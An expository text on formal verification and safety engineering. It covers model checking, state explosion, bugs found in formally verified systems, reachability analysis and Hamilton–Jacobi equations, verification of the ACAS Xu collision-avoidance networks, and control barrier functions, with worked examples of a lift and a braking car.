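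A lift with three floors starts at floor 1 with its doors closed. Its controller moves the car only when the doors are closed and opens them only at a floor. The first round of the search adds "floor 1, doors open" and "between 1 and 2, doors closed". After five rounds the collection contains eight of the ten possible states, and the sixth round adds none. The two missing states are those with the doors open between floors, so the lift has the door property. If the search had found one of them, the steps leading to it would have been a bad prefix, which the programmer could use to see how the failure happens.

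This method is called model checking. In *Model Checking*, Clarke recalls proposing it in the early 1980s with two graduate students, E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla, around the same time that Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille developed a similar technique in Grenoble. It works for systems that have finitely many states or can be reduced to finitely many. For the program that keeps adding y to x, a plain search would run forever because every step produces a new value of x.

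Checking every state can be infeasible even when the number of states is finite, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number. With 300 such variables, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible states. A computer that had examined a billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Computer scientists call this the state explosion problem. Tripakis (2019), in a set of lecture slides titled *State explosion*, notes that ten bits of memory give 1,024 states, which a modern tool can handle easily, while the smallest cache of a single processor core has 2 to the power of about half a million. Tripakis calls state explosion the number one problem in formal verification and says it is still unsolved, though the situation is much better than it was 40 years earlier.

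Part of the improvement came from storing sets of states as formulas. The formula "the first variable is true" describes half of those 10⁹⁰ states, and a tool can compute the possible next states for all of them at once. How well this works depends on the system, because some sets of states have no short formula.

Abstraction reduces the number of states by ignoring detail. In the program that adds y to x, suppose we record only whether each variable is negative, zero or positive. The program starts with x zero and y positive. One step makes x positive, and further steps change nothing, so the search ends after finding two abstract states, neither of which has a negative x. This proves that x is never negative, even though the real program has infinitely many states. The proof is valid because every step of the real program has a matching step in the abstract one, so if no abstract execution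 reaches a bad state, no real execution does either.

The abstract program may also do things that the real one cannot. If we record only the sign of x and ignore y, the abstraction has to allow a step from a positive x to a negative one, and the search reports a violation that could never happen. Some tools then test whether the reported path is possible in the real program. If it isn't, they restore some of the missing detail, such as the sign of y, which the induction also failed without, and search again.

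When a search ends without finding a bad state, the set of states it has collected is an inductive invariant, because the set contains the initial states and no step leads out of it.

### Why no algorithm works for every program

No algorithm can take any program with unlimited memory and correctly answer whether it ever reaches a bad state. Such an algorithm would also let us tell whether any program stops, because we could first change the program so that it enters a bad state when it stops and at no other time. Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules this out. If an algorithm could always tell whether a program stops, we could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong.

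A systematic search will eventually find a bad state if the program can reach one, because the violation happens after finitely many steps. But if no bad state is reachable, the search may run forever, and no other method can settle the question for all programs.

This result concerns a single algorithm that must be right about all programs. It doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs, such as the proof that x ≥ 0, which took a few lines despite the infinite number of states. Toolmakers work around the limit by restricting the programs they accept, by letting the tool return "unknown", or by asking a person to supply the invariant and having the computer check it.

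Any fixed, trustworthy system of proof will fail to prove the safety of some safe programs. If it could prove them all, we could search for a bad state and for a proof of safety at the same time, and one search would always succeed. That would give us an algorithm for deciding whether any program is safe, and no such algorithm can exist. In practice, people seldom need to prove things about arbitrary programs. Lamport recommended designing a program and its proof together, so that the programmer knows from the beginning why the program should work.

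### Bugs in verified systems

A proof covers a model of a program under stated assumptions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for what goes wrong outside those limits in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three systems that each run on several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep servers in agreement about a sequence of operations even when some servers fail. The third, Chapar, stores data on several servers and should never show a client the effect of an update without its cause. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and tested it with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk.

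"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost everything in the snapshot. Another bug was in code generated from a verified function, which ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Safety properties often permit this, and the developers of Verdi and Chapar had not tried to prove liveness.

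Two bugs were in specifications. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that stops a repeated request from being carried out twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification was never meant to include this guarantee. In Chapar, an assertion in a test program repeated the condition the program had just checked, so the assertion could never fail.

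The other three were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output too early, so it missed the message that the prover had crashed and would then approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although the researchers looked for such bugs specifically. In a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the lack of protocol bugs makes sense, because a mistake in verified code survives only if another mistake in the specification or the tools hides it,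 whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

### Larger proofs and what they assume

Proofs have traditionally been much longer than the programs they cover. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the operating system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and adding one feature led to about a person-year of re-verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, most of them written by AI agents, and took 102 days.

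Their main theorem limits what the system can print on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a stated list of errors, however the processor cores interleave their steps and even if the power fails. The proof applies to the compiled kernel, so it does not rely on the compiler being correct. But the theorem is a safety property, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. The two researchers ran the system in an emulator to check that it does produce output.

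The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one of which closely resembles the problem of two producers sharing a buffer. Kernel messages and the output of user programs both go into a serial port's queue. The two parts of the kernel that write to the queue each checked that it had room first, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved each part correct separately. They could not combine the proofs, because after one part checked for room, the other could fill the last space before the first part wrote to it. They fixed the bug by making both parts use the same lock.

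They found two more bugs outside xv6, one in the official description of the processor and one in the tool that translates it for the proof checker Lean. Proofs always depend on components like these. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) uses the standard term "trusted computing base" for everything that a system relies on but the verification does not cover, and concludes that "no proof about a real-world artifact is ever fully complete and self-contained". The trusted computing base for xv6 includes the environment model, which describes the processor, memory and devices. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared this model with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, the modelled disk carried out requests strictly in order while the emulator's disk could reorder them, so a proof that assumes the modelled disk does not cover the emulator's.

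A theorem's assumptions can also leave it with almost no content. Late in the project, the two researchers learned that their theorem about crash recovery assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh disk. The proof checker had rightly accepted the proof, since the conclusion followed from the assumptions, but the theorem didn't cover restarting with a damaged disk, which is the case recovery is meant to handle.

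Other requirements are left out of the specification. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, using 237,000 lines of Lean. They proved that the code computes the right results without failing, but not that it keeps secrets from an attacker who measures, for example, its running time. Its programmers wrote it with such attacks in mind, and SymCrypt's developers test the compiled program for these leaks.

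Tests of a verified compression program had results similar to those of the 2017 study. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that 105 million test runs in 2026 found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and a way to crash the program's unverified code for reading archive files.

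The proof checker itself may be wrong. In the 2017 study, the serious tool bugs were all outside the part that checks the reasoning. In July 2026, however, Lean (2026) announced a bug in its kernel, the small core that every Lean proof depends on. Someone deliberately exploiting the bug could get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, from which any theorem follows. Openwall (2026) reports that three days before the announcement, a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, had passed both the kernel and a separately written checker. The second checker had a different bug, and a single false proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel and promised to invest in more independent checkers.

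## Safe sets in physical systems, computed by reachability

A program can usually avoid a bad state by not taking the step that leads to it, but momentum can carry a moving car into one whatever its controller does. A controller for a physical system therefore has to keep the system out of bad states and out of every state from which no control action can prevent one. Control engineers find these states by reachability analysis, which calculates where a system can go from given states, or which states lead to a given outcome.

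### A car heading for a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so this one needs at least 400/10 = 40 metres. If it is only 30 metres from the wall, it can no longer avoid crashing, even though it has not crashed yet. Braking as hard as possible over those 30 metres lowers the square of its speed by 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so it hits the wall at 10 m/s.

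The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states in which the car has not yet crashed. It contains only the states in which

distance ≥ v²/(2a).

Looking one step ahead is not enough to keep the car in this set. Suppose a rule checks the car once a second and forbids only the actions that would cause a crash within the next second. The car starts 45 metres from the wall and holds its speed at 20 m/s. After one second it is 25 metres away, and after two it is 5 metres away, and the rule has not yet forbidden anything. At that point every action leads to a crash, and even with full braking the car hits the wall at almost 19 m/s.

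*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to blocking only the actions that lead directly to an unsafe state, because the real mistake may have happened many steps earlier. Its method for repairing a faulty controller searches backwards for that mistake. If no action at the failing step has a safe continuation, the method goes back one step and looks for a continuation one step longer. For this car, the search would reject the states at 5 and 25 metres and stop at 45 metres, where braking still works.

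The safe set also supplies the invariant that an inductive proof needs. The condition "the distance is at least v²/(2a)" is inductive if the controller brakes fully at the boundary. The distance to the wall and the stopping distance then both shrink at v metres per second, so the state moves along the edge of the set without crossing it, as Nagumo's condition requires. "The car has not hit the wall" is not inductive, because a car at 30 metres satisfies it and then crashes.

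### Backward reachable sets and the largest invariant set

To find the safe set of a more complicated system, engineers start from the bad states and work backwards. A **backward reachable set** contains the states from which, whatever the controller does, the system will be in a bad state at the end of a given period. A **backward reachable tube** contains the states from which it will enter a bad state at some time during the period.

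For a car at 20 m/s, the tube grows as the period gets longer. Under full braking, the car covers 17.5 metres in the first second, so the one-second tube contains distances below 17.5 metres. The limits for two, three and four seconds are 30, 37.5 and 40 metres. The car has then stopped, so the tube grows no further at this speed. With unlimited time, the tube contains exactly the states in which the distance is less than v²/(2a).

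The states outside this final tube form the largest controlled invariant set that contains no bad states. A set is controlled invariant if some controller can make it forward invariant. From any state outside the tube, some way of controlling the car avoids the wall forever and never enters the tube. Any larger set would include a state from which a crash is certain.

One smaller controlled invariant set contains the states in which the distance is at least v²/4, since a controller can stay in it by braking at only 2 m/s². This gives the passengers a gentler ride, but a car travelling at 20 m/s must start braking 100 metres from the wall. The largest set leaves the controller the most freedom. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains that a system that starts outside the tube stays safe as long as it applies the safe control at the tube's boundary, and that it can do anything elsewhere.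 Filters built from barrier functions use the same idea.

A formula from school physics solves the problem for the car, but Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. The same is true for programs. Verification tools therefore often calculate a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Like the abstractions used for programs, this set can prove a system safe but can also raise false alarms.

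### Treating disturbances as an opponent

Wind, slopes and other drivers also affect the car, so reachability analysis gives the environment model a second input, called the disturbance, and limits the values it can take. It treats the disturbance as an opponent that tries to cause a crash. A state is safe only if the controller can avoid the bad states under every permitted disturbance.

Suppose the road may slope downhill anywhere, reducing the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the steepest slope continues all the way to the wall, and the car slows by only 4 m/s². The condition becomes distance ≥ v²/8, so a car at 20 m/s must start braking at 50 metres instead of 40. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (Chai and Sanfelice, 2020) calls the corresponding property robust controlled forward invariance, meaning that the state stays in the set whatever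 the disturbance. In one of the paper's examples, a controller keeps a ball bouncing within a desired range of heights even though the speed lost at each bounce is uncertain.

The usual formulation also lets the disturbance respond instantly to the controller's choice. Suppose the car can pass a pedestrian on the left or the right. If the pedestrian can always step to whichever side the car has just chosen, neither side is safe. A real pedestrian would have to guess, so the analysis may reject some states from which a real car would usually pass safely. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* describes this as an informational advantage for the disturbance, which makes the resulting definition of safety conservative.

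### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability expresses this contest as an equation. We describe the system by ẋ = f(x, u, d), where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control and d is the disturbance. We then choose a function ℓ(x) that is negative exactly in the bad states. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the wall, which becomes negative if the car goes past it.

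The value function V(x, t) is the smallest value that ℓ takes between time t and the end of the period, T, if the controller does its best to keep ℓ high and the disturbance does its worst. If V is negative, the state is in the tube. V satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, where H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d),

and at the end of the period V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

The gradient ∇V describes how V changes with each part of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. H is the best rate the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the time left, since a state may become safer when less time remains for something to go wrong. The term ℓ(x) − V cannot be negative, because the smallest future value of ℓ cannot exceed its present value.

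The equation requires the smaller of the two expressions to be zero. If ℓ(x) − V is zero, the system is at its worst point now. Otherwise the worst point is still to come, and V stays constant as the system moves towards it under the best control and the worst disturbance.

For the car on a level road with plenty of time, V = distance − v²/(2a). At 45 metres and 20 m/s, V is 5, so the car can stop 5 metres short of the wall. At 30 metres and the same speed, V is −10, because the equations of motion don't include the wall and the modelled car would stop 10 metres past it. We can check that this V satisfies the equation. With control u as the acceleration, V changes at the rate −v − (v/a)u, which is zero under full braking (u = −a). If the car holds its speed at 20 m/s, V falls by 20 metres every second.

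Without the term ℓ(x) − V, the equation would account for only the state at the end of the period, time T. The modelled car could then pass through the wall, reverse out before T and count as safe. *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) credits Mitchell and colleagues (2005) with the modified equation that prevents this. The modification has the effect of "freezing" a trajectory once it enters the target set, so entering the set works like a bad prefix.

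### Grids and learned approximations

The standard way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid. A computer sets V equal to ℓ at every grid point for time T and then works backwards in small time steps. This is practical for the car, which has only two state variables, because a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points.

Each further variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Six variables give a trillion points, which take up eight terabytes at eight bytes each. A model of two aircraft, each with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, has eight variables and needs 10,000 times as much memory. A better choice of coordinates can remove some variables, but memory still grows exponentially with the number that remain, so grid methods become infeasible beyond a handful of dimensions.

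One alternative is to train a neural network to approximate V. DeepReach, a method by Bansal and Tomlin, does this by sampling states and times and adjusting the network to reduce its errors in the equation. It needs no grid, so the amount of computation depends more on how complicated V is than on the number of variables, and it can approximate V for systems far too large for a grid. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) develops the method further.

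Using a neural network loses the safety guarantee, because the network can fit the equation well at the sampled points and still be wrong between them. Errors matter most near the boundary of the safe set. If the car is 38 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the true value is −2. A network that outputs +1 is off by only three metres, but it labels an unavoidable crash as safe. Engineers could require an output of at least 3 before treating a state as safe, but they would need to prove that the error never exceeds three metres for any possible input to the network.

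### A road that is wetter than the model

Even an exact solution applies only to the modelled car. Suppose the analysis assumes braking at 5 m/s² and certifies that a car 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is safe, since it needs only 40 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres. Braking over 45 metres lowers the square of its speed from 400 to 40, so it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. As with the lift's worn brake, the mistake is in the environment model, not the proof.

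If the model had included a disturbance of up to 1 m/s², as it did for the slope, the controller would have started braking at 50 metres and stopped in time. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², a car that started braking at 50 metres would still crash, at about 14 m/s. A larger allowance covers more roads but leaves the car less room to drive. If the model allows the brakes to fail completely, the car is safe only when stationary. The equation doesn't determine how large the allowance should be, so somebody has to measure how cars brake on real roads and decide which conditions the guarantee should cover.

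### What researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to give its own aircraft, the ownship, one of five instructions. The instructions are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Weak turns change the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and strong turns by 3.

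Its designers calculated the best instruction for each situation and stored the results in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even after the designers reduced the table by a factor of about 180, it takes up more than two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table.

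Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined a version with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous instructions and nine values for the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The network for the current combination receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds, and gives each instruction a score. The system then selects the instruction with the lowest score.

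Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which of these two modes each unit was in, the network would be a set of linear equations, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates a property without first fixing every unit's mode. It temporarily lets some units break the ReLU rule, tries to correct them, and considers a unit's two modes separately only when repeated corrections fail. If it rules out every case, no violating input exists. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties, each for a stated range of inputs.

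| Property | Networks where it held | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| If it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, the output is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
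| If it is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If it is at least 12,000 feet away, the output is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last output was "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
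| If the intruder is near and the last output was "weak right", the output is "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If it is at least 36,000 feet away and the last output was "strong left", the output is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous instruction. The violation of the eighth property was a real discrepancy with the table, which Katz and colleagues said retraining would address.

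These results cover every input in the stated ranges, which no number of simulations could do. But each result concerns a single output, which may not prevent a collision even if it is correct. The third property, for example, covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet, while researchers count anything closer than 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the state is already in the backward reachable tube, and a network can satisfy the property without preventing a near mid-air collision. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the networks' instructions avoids collisions.

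### The same networks with moving aircraft

Bak and Tran (2022) took up that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They combined all 45 networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft, so that each instruction affected the next network's inputs. The system issued an instruction every second. The initial states were those in which the aircraft were just outside the system's range, more than 60,760 feet (about 18 kilometres) apart. The ownship could fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

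They also assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the ownship followed each instruction exactly and immediately. Any failure under these conditions could not be due to bad data or a slow pilot.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions. They first changed the system to round each state to a grid before running a network, with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. They then divided the near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated the states one second earlier that could have led to it, ran the networks on the rounded states, and kept only those where the networks would have given the required instruction. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were far enough apart to count as an initial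 state.

The search usually found a route from an initial state to a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting positions without rounding, the aircraft collided again. In one encounter, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. The ownship had already cleared the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back, and the aircraft came within about 250 feet of each other. Flying straight would have avoided this, so the initial state was outside the backward reachable tube and the danger came from the networks.

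Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid, they proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which do not round their inputs. When they searched speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.

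Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the simulations produced only about seven collisions in 150 million encounters.

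The collisions show that the early prototype lacks the safety property, but they don't show how often it would fail in real traffic. Designers of such systems usually compare the number of near mid-air collisions in simulations with and without the system. By that measure, a system can be a large improvement and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

### Later results

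Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved that networks inspired by ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, were safe for either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres. However, their horizontal system used smaller networks and fixed aircraft speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They also found that looser limits on the aircraft's motion could lead to unsafe encounters.

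Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit that most such analyses have. They started with an existing proof for vertical collision avoidance, which consisted of an inductive invariant and a rule stating which instructions are safe in each state. They then checked whether each neural network gives only instructions that the rule allows in states that satisfy the invariant. If it does, the existing proof also applies to the network, for flights of any length.

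For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks they examined passed and six failed. In one failure, the previous instruction was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network switched to an instruction to descend at that rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed produced counterexamples. The analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" outputs. The three researchers separately trained a network to steer an airship in the wind. It performed very well on average, but they proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space because of unlikely gusts.

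Checking single outputs has become much easier since 2017, but analysing a network together with the system it controls is still hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, which make up 186 of its test problems. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) improves on earlier tools for networks that control systems with nonlinear dynamics, but reports that the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

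Christensen and colleagues avoid the need to trust the network. They compare its output with the original table at every point of the table's grid and store the mismatched points in a smaller table, which the aircraft's computer checks first. In their best designs for two simplified systems, the network alone agrees with the original table for at least 97 per cent of the data, and the combination agrees at every grid point. This agreement does not establish that the table itself prevents collisions, and Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

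## Control barrier functions

Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equation gives the largest safe set, but the computation becomes infeasible for systems with more than a handful of variables. With a control barrier function, engineers instead propose a safe set by writing down a function h of the state, and then check that in every state of the set some allowed input satisfies a certain inequality. A controller that always chooses such an input keeps the system in the set without calculating where the system might go.

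### The condition on h

The safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary contains those where h(x) = 0. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, Nagumo's condition becomes a formula:

the safe set is forward invariant if and only if ḣ(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

This version requires the gradient of h to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary. Suppose x must stay at or above zero, and an engineer chooses h = x³. If x falls at a constant rate of 1, then ḣ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary. The condition seems to hold, yet x falls below zero. With h = x, the gradient is 1 and ḣ is −1, so the condition clearly fails.

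Nagumo's condition restricts the system only on the boundary. A controller that relied on it alone could take no account of the boundary until the system reached it, and would then have to change its output abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, warn that such controllers may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is much too strict because a system at h = 5 could never move to a state where h = 4, even if both states were far from danger.

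Their own condition lies between these two. The function h is a **control barrier function** if, in every state x of the safe set, some allowed input u gives

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The designer chooses α, which must be strictly increasing and satisfy α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so the condition there is the same as Nagumo's. Inside the set, h may decrease, and the larger it is, the faster it may decrease. With α(h) = 0.5h, for example, h may fall at a rate of at most half its current value per second, so it can approach zero but never reach it.

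Suppose a point moves at speed u towards a wall at x = 10, and a controller sets u directly. Let h = 10 − x, the distance to the wall, so that ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At x = 2 the speed limit is 4, so the point can move at the requested speed of 3. The limit falls to 3 at x = 4 and to 1 at x = 8, where the controller must cut the speed to 1. The point slows down gradually from x = 4 onwards, takes about 2.2 seconds to get from there to x = 8, and never reaches the wall. If the condition had been ḣ ≥ 0, the point could not have moved towards the wall at all.

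The choice of α determines how early the point starts to slow, but it doesn't change the safe set. With α(h) = 5h, the point could keep moving at 3 until it was 0.6 from the wall, but it would then have to slow down ten times as sharply.

### Why distance is the wrong function for a car

A car's controller sets its acceleration, not its speed. Let d be the distance to a wall, v the car's forward speed and u its acceleration, which is −a under full braking. If h = d, then ḣ = −v, which does not depend on u. If the car reaches the wall at any positive speed, ḣ is negative however hard the car brakes, so distance is not a control barrier function for the car.

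The stopping distance supplies one that works:

h = d − v²/(2a).

The function h is the car's value function V from the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so ḣ = −v − (v/a)u, which is zero under full braking. Since −α(h) is never positive when h ≥ 0, full braking satisfies the condition throughout the safe set.

Usually the car can brake more gently. With a = 5 m/s², α(h) = 0.5h and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition becomes u ≤ 0 at 80 metres from the wall, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 60 metres, and fully at 40 metres. A controller that acted only at the edge of the backward reachable tube would hold its speed until 40 metres and then brake as hard as it could.

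### Changing a command as little as possible

Engineers usually add a barrier function to an existing controller as a filter. They describe the system by ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is its motion without any input and g is the effect of the input. The existing controller proposes an input k(x), and the filter finds the closest input that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

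This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a square and the constraint is linear in u. Computers can solve small problems of this type in milliseconds. If the proposed input satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest point on the edge of the permitted region.

Suppose the point at x = 8 can also move sideways, and its controller outputs a speed of 3 towards the wall and 2 along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 and leaves the speed along it at 2, since moving along the wall doesn't change h.

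The same program can include a goal that the system may sometimes have to give up. In adaptive cruise control, a car should reach the speed its driver has set, but it must also keep a minimum time gap τ behind the car in front. Ames and colleagues express the gap requirement using h = D − τv, where D is the distance between the cars and v is the following car's speed. They make the gap a hard constraint and the set speed a soft one, which the program can violate at a penalty. Behind a slower car, the following car therefore drives below its set speed to keep the gap.

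### The two theorems

The main theorem assumes that h is a control barrier function with a continuous gradient that is nonzero on the boundary of the safe set. Any Lipschitz continuous controller whose inputs satisfy the barrier condition then makes the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity limits how sharply the input can change with the state, so the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state. Because α(h) is zero on the boundary, the barrier condition prevents h from decreasing there, and forward invariance follows from Nagumo's theorem. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues proved in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2015) that the quadratic program yields such a controller if the input has no limits and affects ḣ in every state.

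If the condition also holds in a region around the safe set, a system that leaves the set will move back towards it. Outside the set h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. In the first example, a point at x = 11 would have to retreat at a speed of at least 0.5. But once the car is outside its safe set, even full braking gives only ḣ = 0, so the condition fails and the car will hit the wall.

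The converse theorem applies to compact (closed and bounded) safe sets. Suppose again that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, and that some controller keeps the system in the set. Then h itself is a control barrier function for some α. Under that controller, ḣ is at least zero on the boundary by Nagumo's theorem. Because the set is compact, the fastest rate at which h can fall is finite at each value of h and approaches zero near the boundary, so some increasing function α bounds that rate throughout the set. The α a designer chooses may still be too strict.

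For unbounded sets the converse can fail. Suppose y must stay at or above zero and falls at the rate x²y, where x can be any number but stays constant during a run. If y starts above zero, it never reaches zero. But with h = y, no single α works, because at any given positive y, a larger x makes y fall faster, without limit. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, show that one function may be a control barrier function for an unbounded set while another function describing the same set is not. They also construct a system with a nonlinear input for which a control barrier function exists but no continuous controller can satisfy its condition, because the inputs that satisfy it form two separate groups and the controller would have to jump from one to the other.

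### Finding a barrier function

The converse theorem starts with a set that some controller can already keep invariant, so it helps little in finding such a set. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, describe the search for a suitable barrier function as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Sometimes no such function exists, and *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) develops conditions that a system must meet for one to exist.

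When polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial h by trying to write each expression that must not be negative as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. The unknown coefficients of h are multiplied by other unknowns, so tools hold one group fixed while solving for the other, then swap. The resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

Another approach is to choose an evading manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and define h at each state as the smallest clearance the system would have if it began the manoeuvre there. A car that brakes fully is closest to the wall when it stops, at a distance of d − v²/(2a), so this method produces the function we used above. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which the result is a control barrier function. Its safe set depends on the manoeuvre, so a function based on braking leaves out states from which the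 car could avoid the wall only by swerving.

### Limited and indirect inputs

If the input had no limits and always affected ḣ, any h would be a control barrier function. With limits, the quadratic program may have no solution. Suppose a car must keep its distance from a lorry in front and another approaching from behind. Each constraint may have a valid barrier function, yet the first may require braking when the second forbids it. Panja (2024), in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions*, notes that a poor choice of α can also leave the program without a solution.

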